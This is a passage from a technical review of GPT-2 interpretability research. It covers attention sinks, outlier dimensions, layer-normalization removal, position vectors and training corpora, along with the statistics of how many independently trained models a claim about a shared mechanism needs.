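Softmax-1 is equivalent to fixing Sun and colleagues' **k′** and **v′** at zero, one of the designs that did not prevent massive activations. This is compatible with Kaul and colleagues' results, in which softmax-1 removed the sink but left very large activations. The largest activation at the first position, averaged over layers, fell from 7,018 to 1,134.

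These experiments changed the architecture, so they explain why GPT-2 models have sinks but not why two ordinary copies might differ. They are still useful for judging whether copies share a mechanism. Ran-Milo and colleagues removed parts of OpenAI's finished model and measured how much of the sink remained. Kaul and colleagues left out some of the same parts before training:

| Part | Removed from OpenAI's finished model | Left out before training |
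|---|---|---|
| Query biases (constants that heads add to their queries) | 44.7% of the sink remains | 92% remains |
| Position vectors | 17.5% remains | 64% remains |

The columns are only roughly comparable. Ran-Milo and colleagues measured the share of attention that went to the first token, while Kaul and colleagues measured how often that token received the most attention. Kaul and colleagues also left out the biases of all linear layers, which should include the query biases. Still, the results clearly show that OpenAI's model relies heavily on parts that a GPT-2 trained without them can do without. Retraining is therefore necessary to find out what the architecture needs, since an ablation only shows what one set of weights uses.

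Sun and colleagues' standard model probably formed its sink without query biases too, because nanoGPT leaves them out by default. Anyone who repeats Ran-Milo and colleagues' interventions on a retrained copy will also have to find the dimensions involved, because their numbers will differ between copies. They should look for the dimensions with the most extreme values. In OpenAI's GPT-2 small, the first position's vector has extreme values in three dimensions (138, 378 and 447) after the first MLP. Setting the key weights for these dimensions to zero left 65% of the sink, while doing the same for three random dimensions had no effect.

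Even the location of the attention sink depends on training. Normally, the first token is the only one that every position can attend to. When Kaul and colleagues trained a model in which the first ten tokens could attend to one another, the fifth became the sink. They report only one such model, and there is no obvious reason for the sink to be the fifth token, so training with another seed might have produced a sink at a different token.

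The strength of the sink varies with the training procedure. In Kaul and colleagues' shorter runs of 40,000 steps, the first token received the most attention in about a third of cases, compared with just over half after 320,000 steps in a slightly different architecture. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that sinks form even without weight decay, that moderate weight decay produces them in more heads, and that very large amounts weaken or prevent them. The effect of weight decay might partly explain why Bali and colleagues found heads more stable with AdamW, since idle heads that attend to the first token match one another closely.

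### Outlier dimensions and the optimizer

GPT-2 also has *outlier dimensions*, with unusually large values at every position, not just the first. They can distort comparisons between models. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few dimensions of GPT-2's second-to-last layer had values of up to 3,000 and dominated several standard measures of similarity.

It is surprising that the large values are concentrated in individual dimensions. Rotating the residual stream and changing the weights to match leaves GPT-2's predictions unchanged, so a model could just as well spread the same information over all 768 dimensions. Something in training must therefore treat the dimensions separately.

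Kaul and colleagues suspected that the cause was Adam, the optimizer used to train most GPT-2 copies. Plain gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights along the gradient, so rotating the coordinates rotates the step and changes nothing else. Adam divides each coordinate of the step by that coordinate's typical gradient size. Suppose the first gradient is (3, 4). SGD steps in the direction (3, 4), but Adam's first step is in the direction (1, 1), because it scales both coordinates to the same size. If we rotate the coordinates so that the gradient becomes (5, 0), let Adam take its step, and rotate back, the step is in the direction (3, 4), the same as SGD's. Adam's path therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, unlike SGD's.

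Kaul and colleagues measured outliers with *kurtosis*, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. Values that follow a bell curve have a kurtosis of 3. If one of 768 values is large and the rest are zero, the kurtosis is about 766.

They then trained GPT-2 models with different optimizers, including their own *OrthoAdam*, which rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam, and rotates the step back. All of these models used softmax-1, so that attention sinks would not add outliers of their own, and a simplified normalization with one learned gain for all dimensions:

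| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity | Training length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 | 40,000 steps |
| RMSProp (also scales each coordinate) | 70.5 | 27.4 | 40,000 steps |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 | 8 times longer |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 | 8 times longer |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 | 40,000 steps |

The SGD runs alone would be weak evidence, because both the optimizer and the length of training changed. OrthoAdam is the better test, because models trained with it for as long as with Adam reached nearly the same perplexity but didn't have the outliers.

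Kaul and colleagues conclude that optimizers such as Adam are the main cause of outlier dimensions. Their own results for other kinds of normalization make this doubtful for a standard GPT-2:

| Normalization | Kurtosis with Adam | Kurtosis with OrthoAdam |
|---|---|---|
| One gain for all dimensions | 140.0 | 3.0 |
| A separate gain for each dimension, no centring | 230.4 | 380.9 |
| Layer normalization, as in GPT-2 | 244.7 | 188.4 |

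With GPT-2's own normalization, OrthoAdam lowered kurtosis by only 23%. Separate gains also treat each dimension individually, so they may produce outliers even when the optimizer doesn't. Changing one factor at a time can miss this kind of interaction. Someone who tested OrthoAdam only on a standard GPT-2 would have concluded that the optimizer hardly matters, and someone who tested it only with a single gain, that it explains everything. The study doesn't mention repeating these runs with other seeds, so smaller differences in the table, such as the one between 244.7 and 188.4, could be due to chance.

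Outlier dimensions and the extreme values at the first position seem to have largely separate causes. In Kaul and colleagues' longer runs, OrthoAdam alone lowered kurtosis from 141.5 to 20.2 at later positions, but only from 514.9 to 446.4 at the first position. Softmax-1 alone lowered it to 175.4 at the first position but left it almost unchanged, at 144.2, at later positions.

Copies trained with Adam or AdamW, such as the Stanford and nanoGPT models, should therefore all have outlier dimensions. If the outlier dimensions differ between two copies, the seed alone can explain the difference, because nothing in the architecture favours one dimension over another.

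### Removing layer normalization

Testing what one part of a model does takes less compute with fine-tuning than with retraining, but the result applies only to the weights the fine-tuning started from. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) used fine-tuning to remove layer normalization from all four of OpenAI's GPT-2 models.

Normalization divides each vector by its standard deviation. Baroni and colleagues replaced this divisor with a constant, its average over many tokens. Replacing all the divisors at once ruined the model, so they replaced one at a time and fine-tuned on OpenWebText between replacements. They also penalized differences in the size of the final vectors across positions. GPT-2 small needed 300 fine-tuning steps, and the largest model needed 800.

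The control was a second copy of each model, fine-tuned for just as long with its normalization intact. On OpenWebText, the small model without normalization had a loss of 3.080, compared with 3.013 for the control and 3.101 for OpenAI's original. Comparing it only with the original would have suggested that removing normalization improved the model.

The experiment confirmed that entropy neurons, which Baroni and colleagues call confidence neurons, affect the output through the last normalization's divisor. They identified the same three neurons in all three versions of GPT-2 medium and replaced each neuron's activation with its average. This raised the loss in OpenAI's original but had no effect in the version without normalization. The version without normalization was also overconfident, with an average prediction entropy of 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original.

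A few hundred steps of ordinary fine-tuning left the three neurons with much less effect in the control than in the original. Baroni and colleagues attribute this to their training settings. Continued training alone can thus change a trait considerably, which is another reason for caution when two copies differ in how strongly they show it.

Removing normalization also greatly reduced large activations but left most attention sinks in place. In GPT-2 medium, the length of the first token's vector normally grows to about 3,600 in the early layers, but without normalization it stayed between 300 and 500. The share of heads that gave the first token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%. The penalty on differences in size probably contributed to the shorter vectors, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same shortening in runs without the penalty. In *The Spike, the Sparse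 and the Sink* (2026), two alternative kinds of normalization also suppressed the large activations but left the sinks intact.

A common shortcut for estimating a head's direct effect on the token scores treats the divisor in the final normalization as fixed. Baroni and colleagues found that in OpenAI's GPT-2 small, this estimate was off by about half of the true effect on average. Models without normalization don't have this error, but when comparing heads between ordinary copies, it is better to subtract each head's output and recompute the normalization.

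These results don't show what a GPT-2 would learn if it were trained without layer normalization from the start. Such a model might regulate its confidence in some other way, just as GPT-2 models without query biases still form attention sinks by another mechanism.

### Position vectors

OpenAI's GPT-2 small has 1,024 learned position vectors. They trace a jagged helix when plotted along the three directions in which they vary most. The jaggedness might come from the seed, too little training, or settings such as the learning rate. No one appears to have published a comparison with the Stanford models' position vectors.

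The comparison would be easy because it needs only the weights. If **p**ᵢ is the vector for position *i*, a smooth curve has small second differences, **p**ᵢ₊₁ − 2**p**ᵢ + **p**ᵢ₋₁. Independent noise doesn't cancel in them, and it makes their average squared length six times that of the noise itself (1² + 2² + 1² = 6). So a simple estimate of the noise is

noise = average of ‖**p**ᵢ₊₁ − 2**p**ᵢ + **p**ᵢ₋₁‖² / 6

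Dividing this by the average squared distance of the position vectors from their mean gives the share of their variation that is noise. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change the result, so the models don't need to be aligned. The first few positions should be left out because the first one has a special role in the attention sink.

If the five Stanford models have similar amounts of noise and OpenAI's has much more, the seed is an unlikely cause. Stanford's checkpoints would also show whether the noise shrinks during training. If it does, the noise in OpenAI's model might be due to how long it was trained or to its final learning rate. A clear helix in all five models would show that the shape doesn't depend on the seed or on WebText.

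The noise may make little difference to predictions. When Kaul and colleagues trained a GPT-2 with no position vectors, its perplexity rose only from 26.9 to 27.4.

### Training text

The broadest comparison across corpora looks at what models predict, not how they compute it. Michaelov and colleagues examined 1,418 checkpoints of models trained on OpenWebText or the Pile, including the Stanford models, the Pythia models and 18 new ones. They measured the probability each model gave to particular words in sentences from FineWeb, after removing any sentence that appeared in either training corpus.

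They then tried to predict these probabilities from three simple properties of each word: how common it is, how often it follows the four words before it, and how similar its meaning is to that of the preceding text. These properties explained up to 98% of the variation early in training, and at least half of it at every later point. In all the models, predictions first followed word frequency and later depended more on longer sequences of words. Neither the corpus nor the seed made much difference to this pattern.

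The comparison that comes closest to isolating the effect of the corpus is between Pythia-160M, trained on the Pile, and six new models with the same architecture, trained on OpenWebText. But Pythia-160M also used batches four times as large and processed about 300 billion tokens, compared with 2 billion for the new models. The models trained on OpenWebText generally reached each phase in fewer steps, and either the text or the batch size could be the reason.

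Similar predictions are also weak evidence of similar internals. Twelve of the new models were Mamba or RWKV models, which don't have GPT-2's attention heads. From step 80 on, their word probabilities had a correlation of at least 0.93 with those of the new Pythia models. Models without comparable heads can therefore agree this closely, so agreement between two GPT-2 models doesn't show that their heads match.

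Baroni and colleagues' control models provide some indirect evidence that WebText and OpenWebText differ in ways that affect GPT-2. Ordinary fine-tuning on OpenWebText lowered the loss on that corpus by 0.04 to 0.09 in all four of OpenAI's models, but slightly raised their loss on the Pile. If the models had simply been undertrained, their loss on the Pile should have fallen too. It seems more likely that they were adapting to features of OpenWebText that WebText lacks.

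Document length could be one such difference, since WebText includes shorter pages. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* identifies the distribution of context lengths in training as one of two factors that determine whether sinks form. If OpenAI trained on many short texts, its model's sink might differ from Stanford's for that reason, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it arranged its documents.

No study appears to have trained GPT-2 on two corpora with everything else fixed, used several seeds for each, and compared the resulting neurons, heads or features. Thomas comes close, having trained some models on FineWeb and others on its educational pages, but he did not compare their internals or repeat both versions with different seeds.

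Such a study would cost about $200 for five models on each of two corpora, at the price Willison reported for training GPT-2 small on 10 billion tokens. This would give 10 pairs of models within each corpus and 25 pairs across them. If neurons match as well across corpora as within them, the choice of corpus has no detectable effect on the neurons. Training more models on two separate halves of OpenWebText could show whether new documents of the same kind are enough to change the neurons. The text used to measure the matches should come equally from both corpora, because otherwise a neuron that responds to a phrase found in only one of them would be easy to miss.

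## How many models a claim needs, and what it may then say

Finding the same kind of attention head in all five small Stanford models is not enough to show that GPT-2 generally develops such a head. Five models could easily agree even if many other seeds produced models without it.

### The bound for a small sample

Suppose a fraction *p* of all the models that a recipe could produce have a certain mechanism. The chance that *n* independently trained models all have it is *p*ⁿ. If *p* is 0.7, five models will all have it about 17% of the time, so a perfect result doesn't mean that every seed gives the mechanism. The 95% lower bound is the value of *p* at which a perfect result has a chance of exactly 5%:

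lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

For five models this is 0.55. The same reasoning gives a bound when one model lacks the mechanism:

| Models tested | Lower bound if all have it | Lower bound if all but one have it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

A researcher needs at least five models to claim that most models have a mechanism, and five are enough only if all of them have it. To claim that at least 95% of models have it, the researcher would need 59 models without an exception.

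The calculation assumes that the models are independent draws from one recipe and that the researcher had no reason to expect success in any of them. The model in which someone discovered the mechanism therefore doesn't count. If that was Stanford's model a, only models b to e count, and the bound is 0.47. If it was OpenAI's GPT-2 small, all five Stanford models count and the bound is 0.55, but it applies to Stanford's recipe, not OpenAI's.

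Testing many candidates and reporting the best one also breaks the assumption. If 20 unrelated mechanisms each occur in 55% of models, each has a 5% chance of appearing in all five models tested, and the chance that at least one does is 64%. A researcher who tested 20 candidates can correct for this by replacing 0.05 with 0.05/20, which lowers the bound for five models from 0.55 to 0.30.

### When the method makes mistakes

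The bound also assumes that the method never finds a mechanism that isn't there. If it reports one in a share *f* of the models that lack it, the bound on the true frequency is

(L − f) / (1 − f)

where L is the bound from the table. With five models and a false-positive rate of 20%, the bound falls from 0.55 to 0.44. With a rate of 50%, it is only 0.10.

Misses are less of a problem for the bound, because they make a mechanism look rarer than it is. But they also make it less likely that a method will find the mechanism in every model tested. If every model has the mechanism and the method misses it one time in ten, a test of five models will find it in all five 59% of the time, and a test of ten will find it in all ten only 35% of the time.

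Two circuit searches on the same weights can disagree considerably. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) repeated a search on one model, with the 144 heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small, and varied the prompts. The resulting circuits were more consistent than random circuits of the same size, but still varied, with an instability of 0.27 compared with 0.42 for the random ones. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), Méloux and colleagues found in 2025 that circuits from another common search method also vary between runs on the same data.

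*Certified Circuits* describes a more stable procedure, which combines the results of 1,000 searches that each leave out part of the data. Over 40 repeats on 100 classes of images, the circuits from any two repeats shared 97% of their combined parts on average. This result is for image models, and a stable method can still be wrong in the same way every time, but the result suggests that researchers can reduce this kind of error before they train or download a second model.

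The Stanford checkpoints make it easy to look for false positives. After ten training steps, a model should have hardly any specialized heads. If a test finds the mechanism that early too, its criterion is too loose.

### How often a seed gives an unusual model

One faulty run among five can change a conclusion, so it helps to know how common such runs are. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. It measured each finished model's accuracy on four tests and called a model an outlier if it scored more than two standard deviations from the average for its size.

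Only two of the 50 models were outliers, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model. Crossing the outlier threshold would be weak evidence by itself, since about five of the 200 scores should cross it by chance if the scores follow a bell curve. But the same two runs also had sudden spikes in their training loss. Van der Wal and colleagues summarized the weights at each checkpoint with statistics such as their average size and variance, and grouped the checkpoints into five states. Ordinary runs went through the states in a fixed order. The two outliers departed from that order long before their scores fell. They entered one state too early, never reached the next, and later returned to an earlier one.

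Two of the 50 models (4%) were outliers, and both were among the ten with 410 million parameters. The true rate at that size could be anywhere from about 4% to 51%. None of the 40 smaller models was an outlier, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to 7%. GPT-2 small is closest in size to the 160-million-parameter Pythia, and GPT-2 medium to the 410-million-parameter one. If a fifth of GPT-2 medium runs were outliers, a set of five would include at least one about two-thirds of the time.

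The rule detects rare extremes and would miss a more common split. If three runs out of ten were equally poor, each would be only about 1.5 standard deviations from the average. Models with normal accuracy can also give different answers from each other. By the end of training, agreement between seeds on individual questions was about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For questions with four equally popular answers, two models would choose the same one about 63% of the time.

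Researchers should use a run's loss curve to decide whether to exclude it before they look for the mechanism in that run. Otherwise they may be tempted to drop the one model that lacks the mechanism, which would change the result from four out of five to four out of four and raise the lower bound from 0.34 to 0.47.

The bound for a given model size should count only independent runs of that size. A mechanism found in all 50 Pythia models would justify a bound of only 0.74 for any particular size, not 0.94, because there are only ten models of each size. Bali and colleagues trained each of their small models 50 times, so a claim about one of those could reach 0.94. EleutherAI has also released versions of Pythia-160M that differ from the original only in their initial weights, and others that differ only in data order. These help identify what causes a difference, but they don't count as further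 independent runs because each shares either its data order or its initial weights with the original.

### What has to match

To count how many models have a mechanism, we need a rule for deciding when two models have the same one. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways in which a mechanism in one model can correspond to one in another. Trott took the idea from neurophysiology, where researchers match cell types between animals by properties such as function, timing and connections.

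| Correspondence | What the models share | Example of a claim about GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A component that does a certain job | Each model has a head that copies names |
| Developmental | The point in training at which it appears | The head appears after about 2 billion tokens |
| Positional | Its layer, or its relative depth | The head is in the last third of the layers |
| Relational | Its connections to other components | Earlier heads that detect a repeated name control its attention |
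| Configurational | Its place in weight or activation space | After alignment, its weights lie in the same region |

Trott's "functional" correspondence is stricter than Gurnee and colleagues' functional agreement, because it requires a particular component to do the job. Trott considers it the only correspondence strictly necessary for calling two circuits the same. The others add detail and can make the match more convincing.

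He tested two of them, timing and position, on previous-token heads in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes. He ran text from ten English stories through the models at 16 checkpoints, and calculated how much of its attention each head gives on average to the token just before the current one:

R = 1/(n − 1) · Σᵢ A(i, i − 1), for i from 2 to n

Here A(i, i − 1) is the attention from token *i* to the token before it, and *n* is the number of tokens in the sentence. For each model and checkpoint, Trott kept the score of the best head.

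In all four sizes, strong previous-token heads appeared around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Larger models developed them slightly earlier and reached higher scores. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation in the scores. The layer they appeared in was much less consistent than the timing. In Pythia-14M, which has six layers, the strongest heads were in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others (counting from 1).

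The agreement in timing may be less exact than it looks. Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so heads that formed at step 550 in one seed and step 950 in another would seem to appear together. The best head's score can also stay the same when one head replaces another as the best. The curves for different seeds of one size had an average correlation of 0.99, but those for different sizes still had 0.95, so the correlation barely distinguishes close agreement from loose agreement. The result for position changed when Trott used another measure of previous-token attention, but the timing did not.

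The Stanford models would be a good further test of whether the number of tokens or the number of weight updates determines when previous-token heads appear. Each of their training steps uses a quarter as many tokens as one of Pythia's, so the heads should appear around step 4,000 if tokens determine the timing, or around step 1,000 if weight updates do.

*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) examines how Pythia-14M distinguishes the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". It identifies two heads in layer 3 of the original model that attend from "lamb" to the word before it. Disabling these heads made the model's representations of ambiguous words match human judgments of their meaning less closely.

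They then repeated the search for such heads in nine other seeds, using all 154 checkpoints. The largest changes in attention always came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended most to the informative word was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. So the claim that "layer 3 does this" is true of the original model but would be false for about half of the others.

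The wider claim "layer 3 or 4" held in all nine seeds and would have a bound of 0.72. But the researchers found that range by looking at these nine models, so testing it properly would take new ones.

These two results are also less independent than they seem. Both come from the same Pythia-14M models, and the informative word in the test sentences always came directly before the ambiguous one. When Rivière and Trott put "kind of" between those words, one of the two heads in the original model attended mostly to "of". That head was mainly a previous-token head, so the split between layers may be the same one that Trott measured. Rivière and Trott didn't disable heads in the other seeds, so they showed only that the attention patterns recur.

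Very small models may also vary more than GPT-2 does. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) reports that larger models' predictions become more alike across seeds again late in training, while smaller models' predictions never do.

### Whether one model is enough

Researchers disagree about how much this matters for a circuit found in a single model. Bali and colleagues worry that such a circuit may be peculiar to one training run, which would limit how far anyone could rely on it in safety-critical work. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) go further in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, arguing that a science of AI should explain why training produces a behaviour, and that most circuit research only describes what one finished model does. They point out that when someone finds a circuit in GPT-2 small,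 we usually don't know whether it exists in GPT-2 medium, in another seed or earlier in training.

One objection is that an explanation of one model needs to be true only of that model. If a company wants to know why its deployed system refused a request, it doesn't matter what a model trained from another seed would have done. Trott raises this objection to his own paper and accepts that generalization is no concern for research that aims to describe an individual case, but he answers that interpretability researchers mostly aim for more. He quotes Chris Olah and colleagues, who wrote in 2020 that if universality were mostly false, researchers would have to focus on "a handful of models of particular societal importance". Biderman and colleagues also grant that explaining a finished model has some use, for example in product assurance and compliance.

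A test by He and colleagues can strongly support a claim about one model. It collects interventions until the chance of wrongly asserting the claim is below a chosen limit. They used it to confirm 220 of 223 claims about circuits and a refusal mechanism in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters.

The number of interventions needed depends on how close the claim is to being false. Suppose someone claims that swapping the outputs of certain heads changes a model's answer more than 90% of the time. If the true rate is 95%, confirming the claim with a 5% risk of error takes at least about 180 interventions on average. If the true rate is 91%, it takes at least 5,200. Interventions on one model add nothing to the evidence about models trained from other seeds.

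The two sides are therefore discussing different kinds of claims. One model is enough to show that a head in OpenAI's GPT-2 small lowers the score of a repeated word, and this would still be true if the Stanford models had no such head. Claims about GPT-2 in general, about what models learn from a training corpus, or about the next version of a deployed model need evidence from more models. An updated model has new weights, so an explanation of the old one may not apply to it.

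The argument for studying one model is also weaker for GPT-2 than for a deployed system. Most people who study OpenAI's 2019 weights use them as a convenient example of a language model, so the findings are valuable mainly if they hold in other models. Even a study of a single model needs to repeat its analysis with new prompts, because a circuit that changes with the prompts isn't yet an established fact about any model.

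He and colleagues also illustrate how little one can conclude from a handful of models. They looked for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer in the indirect-object task. To test a set, they replaced its outputs with those from a different sentence and checked how often the model's answer changed to match. OpenAI's GPT-2 small needed three heads, while each of five models that differ only in seed needed two. Each of the six models completed at least 98.9% of the sentences correctly.

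This looks like a difference between OpenAI's recipe and Stanford's, but the evidence is weak. All five Stanford models needed two heads, which puts the lower bound on the share that do at 0.55, so up to 45% of further Stanford models might need a different number. If all six models came from one recipe and exactly one was unusual, the unusual one would be OpenAI's one time in six. The number of heads needed also depends on the success threshold. When He and colleagues required the swap to work more than 95% of the time, some of the five seeds needed two heads and others three, and one language model went from two to three and back during the second half of its training. Comparing success rates would be more informative than comparing head counts.

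### Three claims about one head

Suppose a researcher finds that head 6.4 in OpenAI's GPT-2 small attends from inside a quotation to the opening quotation mark and raises the score of the closing mark. (The head's role is invented.) The researcher could make three claims, each stronger than the last.

The claim "Head 6.4 in OpenAI's GPT-2 small helps the model close quotations" is about one model, so testing it requires no others. The test does require passages that the researcher did not use to find the head, including several kinds of text, such as novels and news reports. Replacing the head's output with its output on similar text without a quotation should lower the score the model gives to the closing quotation mark, and doing the same to other heads in the layer should have less effect. Repeating the test on a second sample of passages would show whether the result depends on the first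 sample.

To claim that "most GPT-2 small models trained with Stanford's recipe have a head that does this," the researcher has to define the head by what it does, and write down the criterion before examining any Stanford model. The search should cover all 144 heads in each of the five models, and the step-10 checkpoints should be used to check for false positives. If all five models pass, the researcher can report that result with a lower bound of 55% on the share of models that have such a head. If only four pass, the bound is 34%, which is too low to support "most," but "four of the five models we tested" is still a useful result.

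The claim *"GPT-2 small develops such a head on different web corpora, with or without dropout"* requires several seeds for each recipe. Training ten models for each combination of two corpora and two dropout settings would cost about $800 at the price Willison reported. If all 40 models have the head, the 95% confidence bound is 0.74 for each recipe taken separately, or 0.65 for each if all four bounds must hold together. Because the researcher chose these recipes rather than drawing them at random, the researcher should name them in the claim, and the bounds don't apply to any other recipe.

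Differences between recipes are harder to establish. If the head appears in all ten models with dropout and in six of ten without it, a gap at least that large would arise about 9% of the time if dropout had no effect. If the head appears in only five of the ten models without dropout, the figure is about 3%.

Even 40 models would not cover OpenAI's own training recipe, because the only GPT-2 small trained with it is the one in which the researcher found the head.
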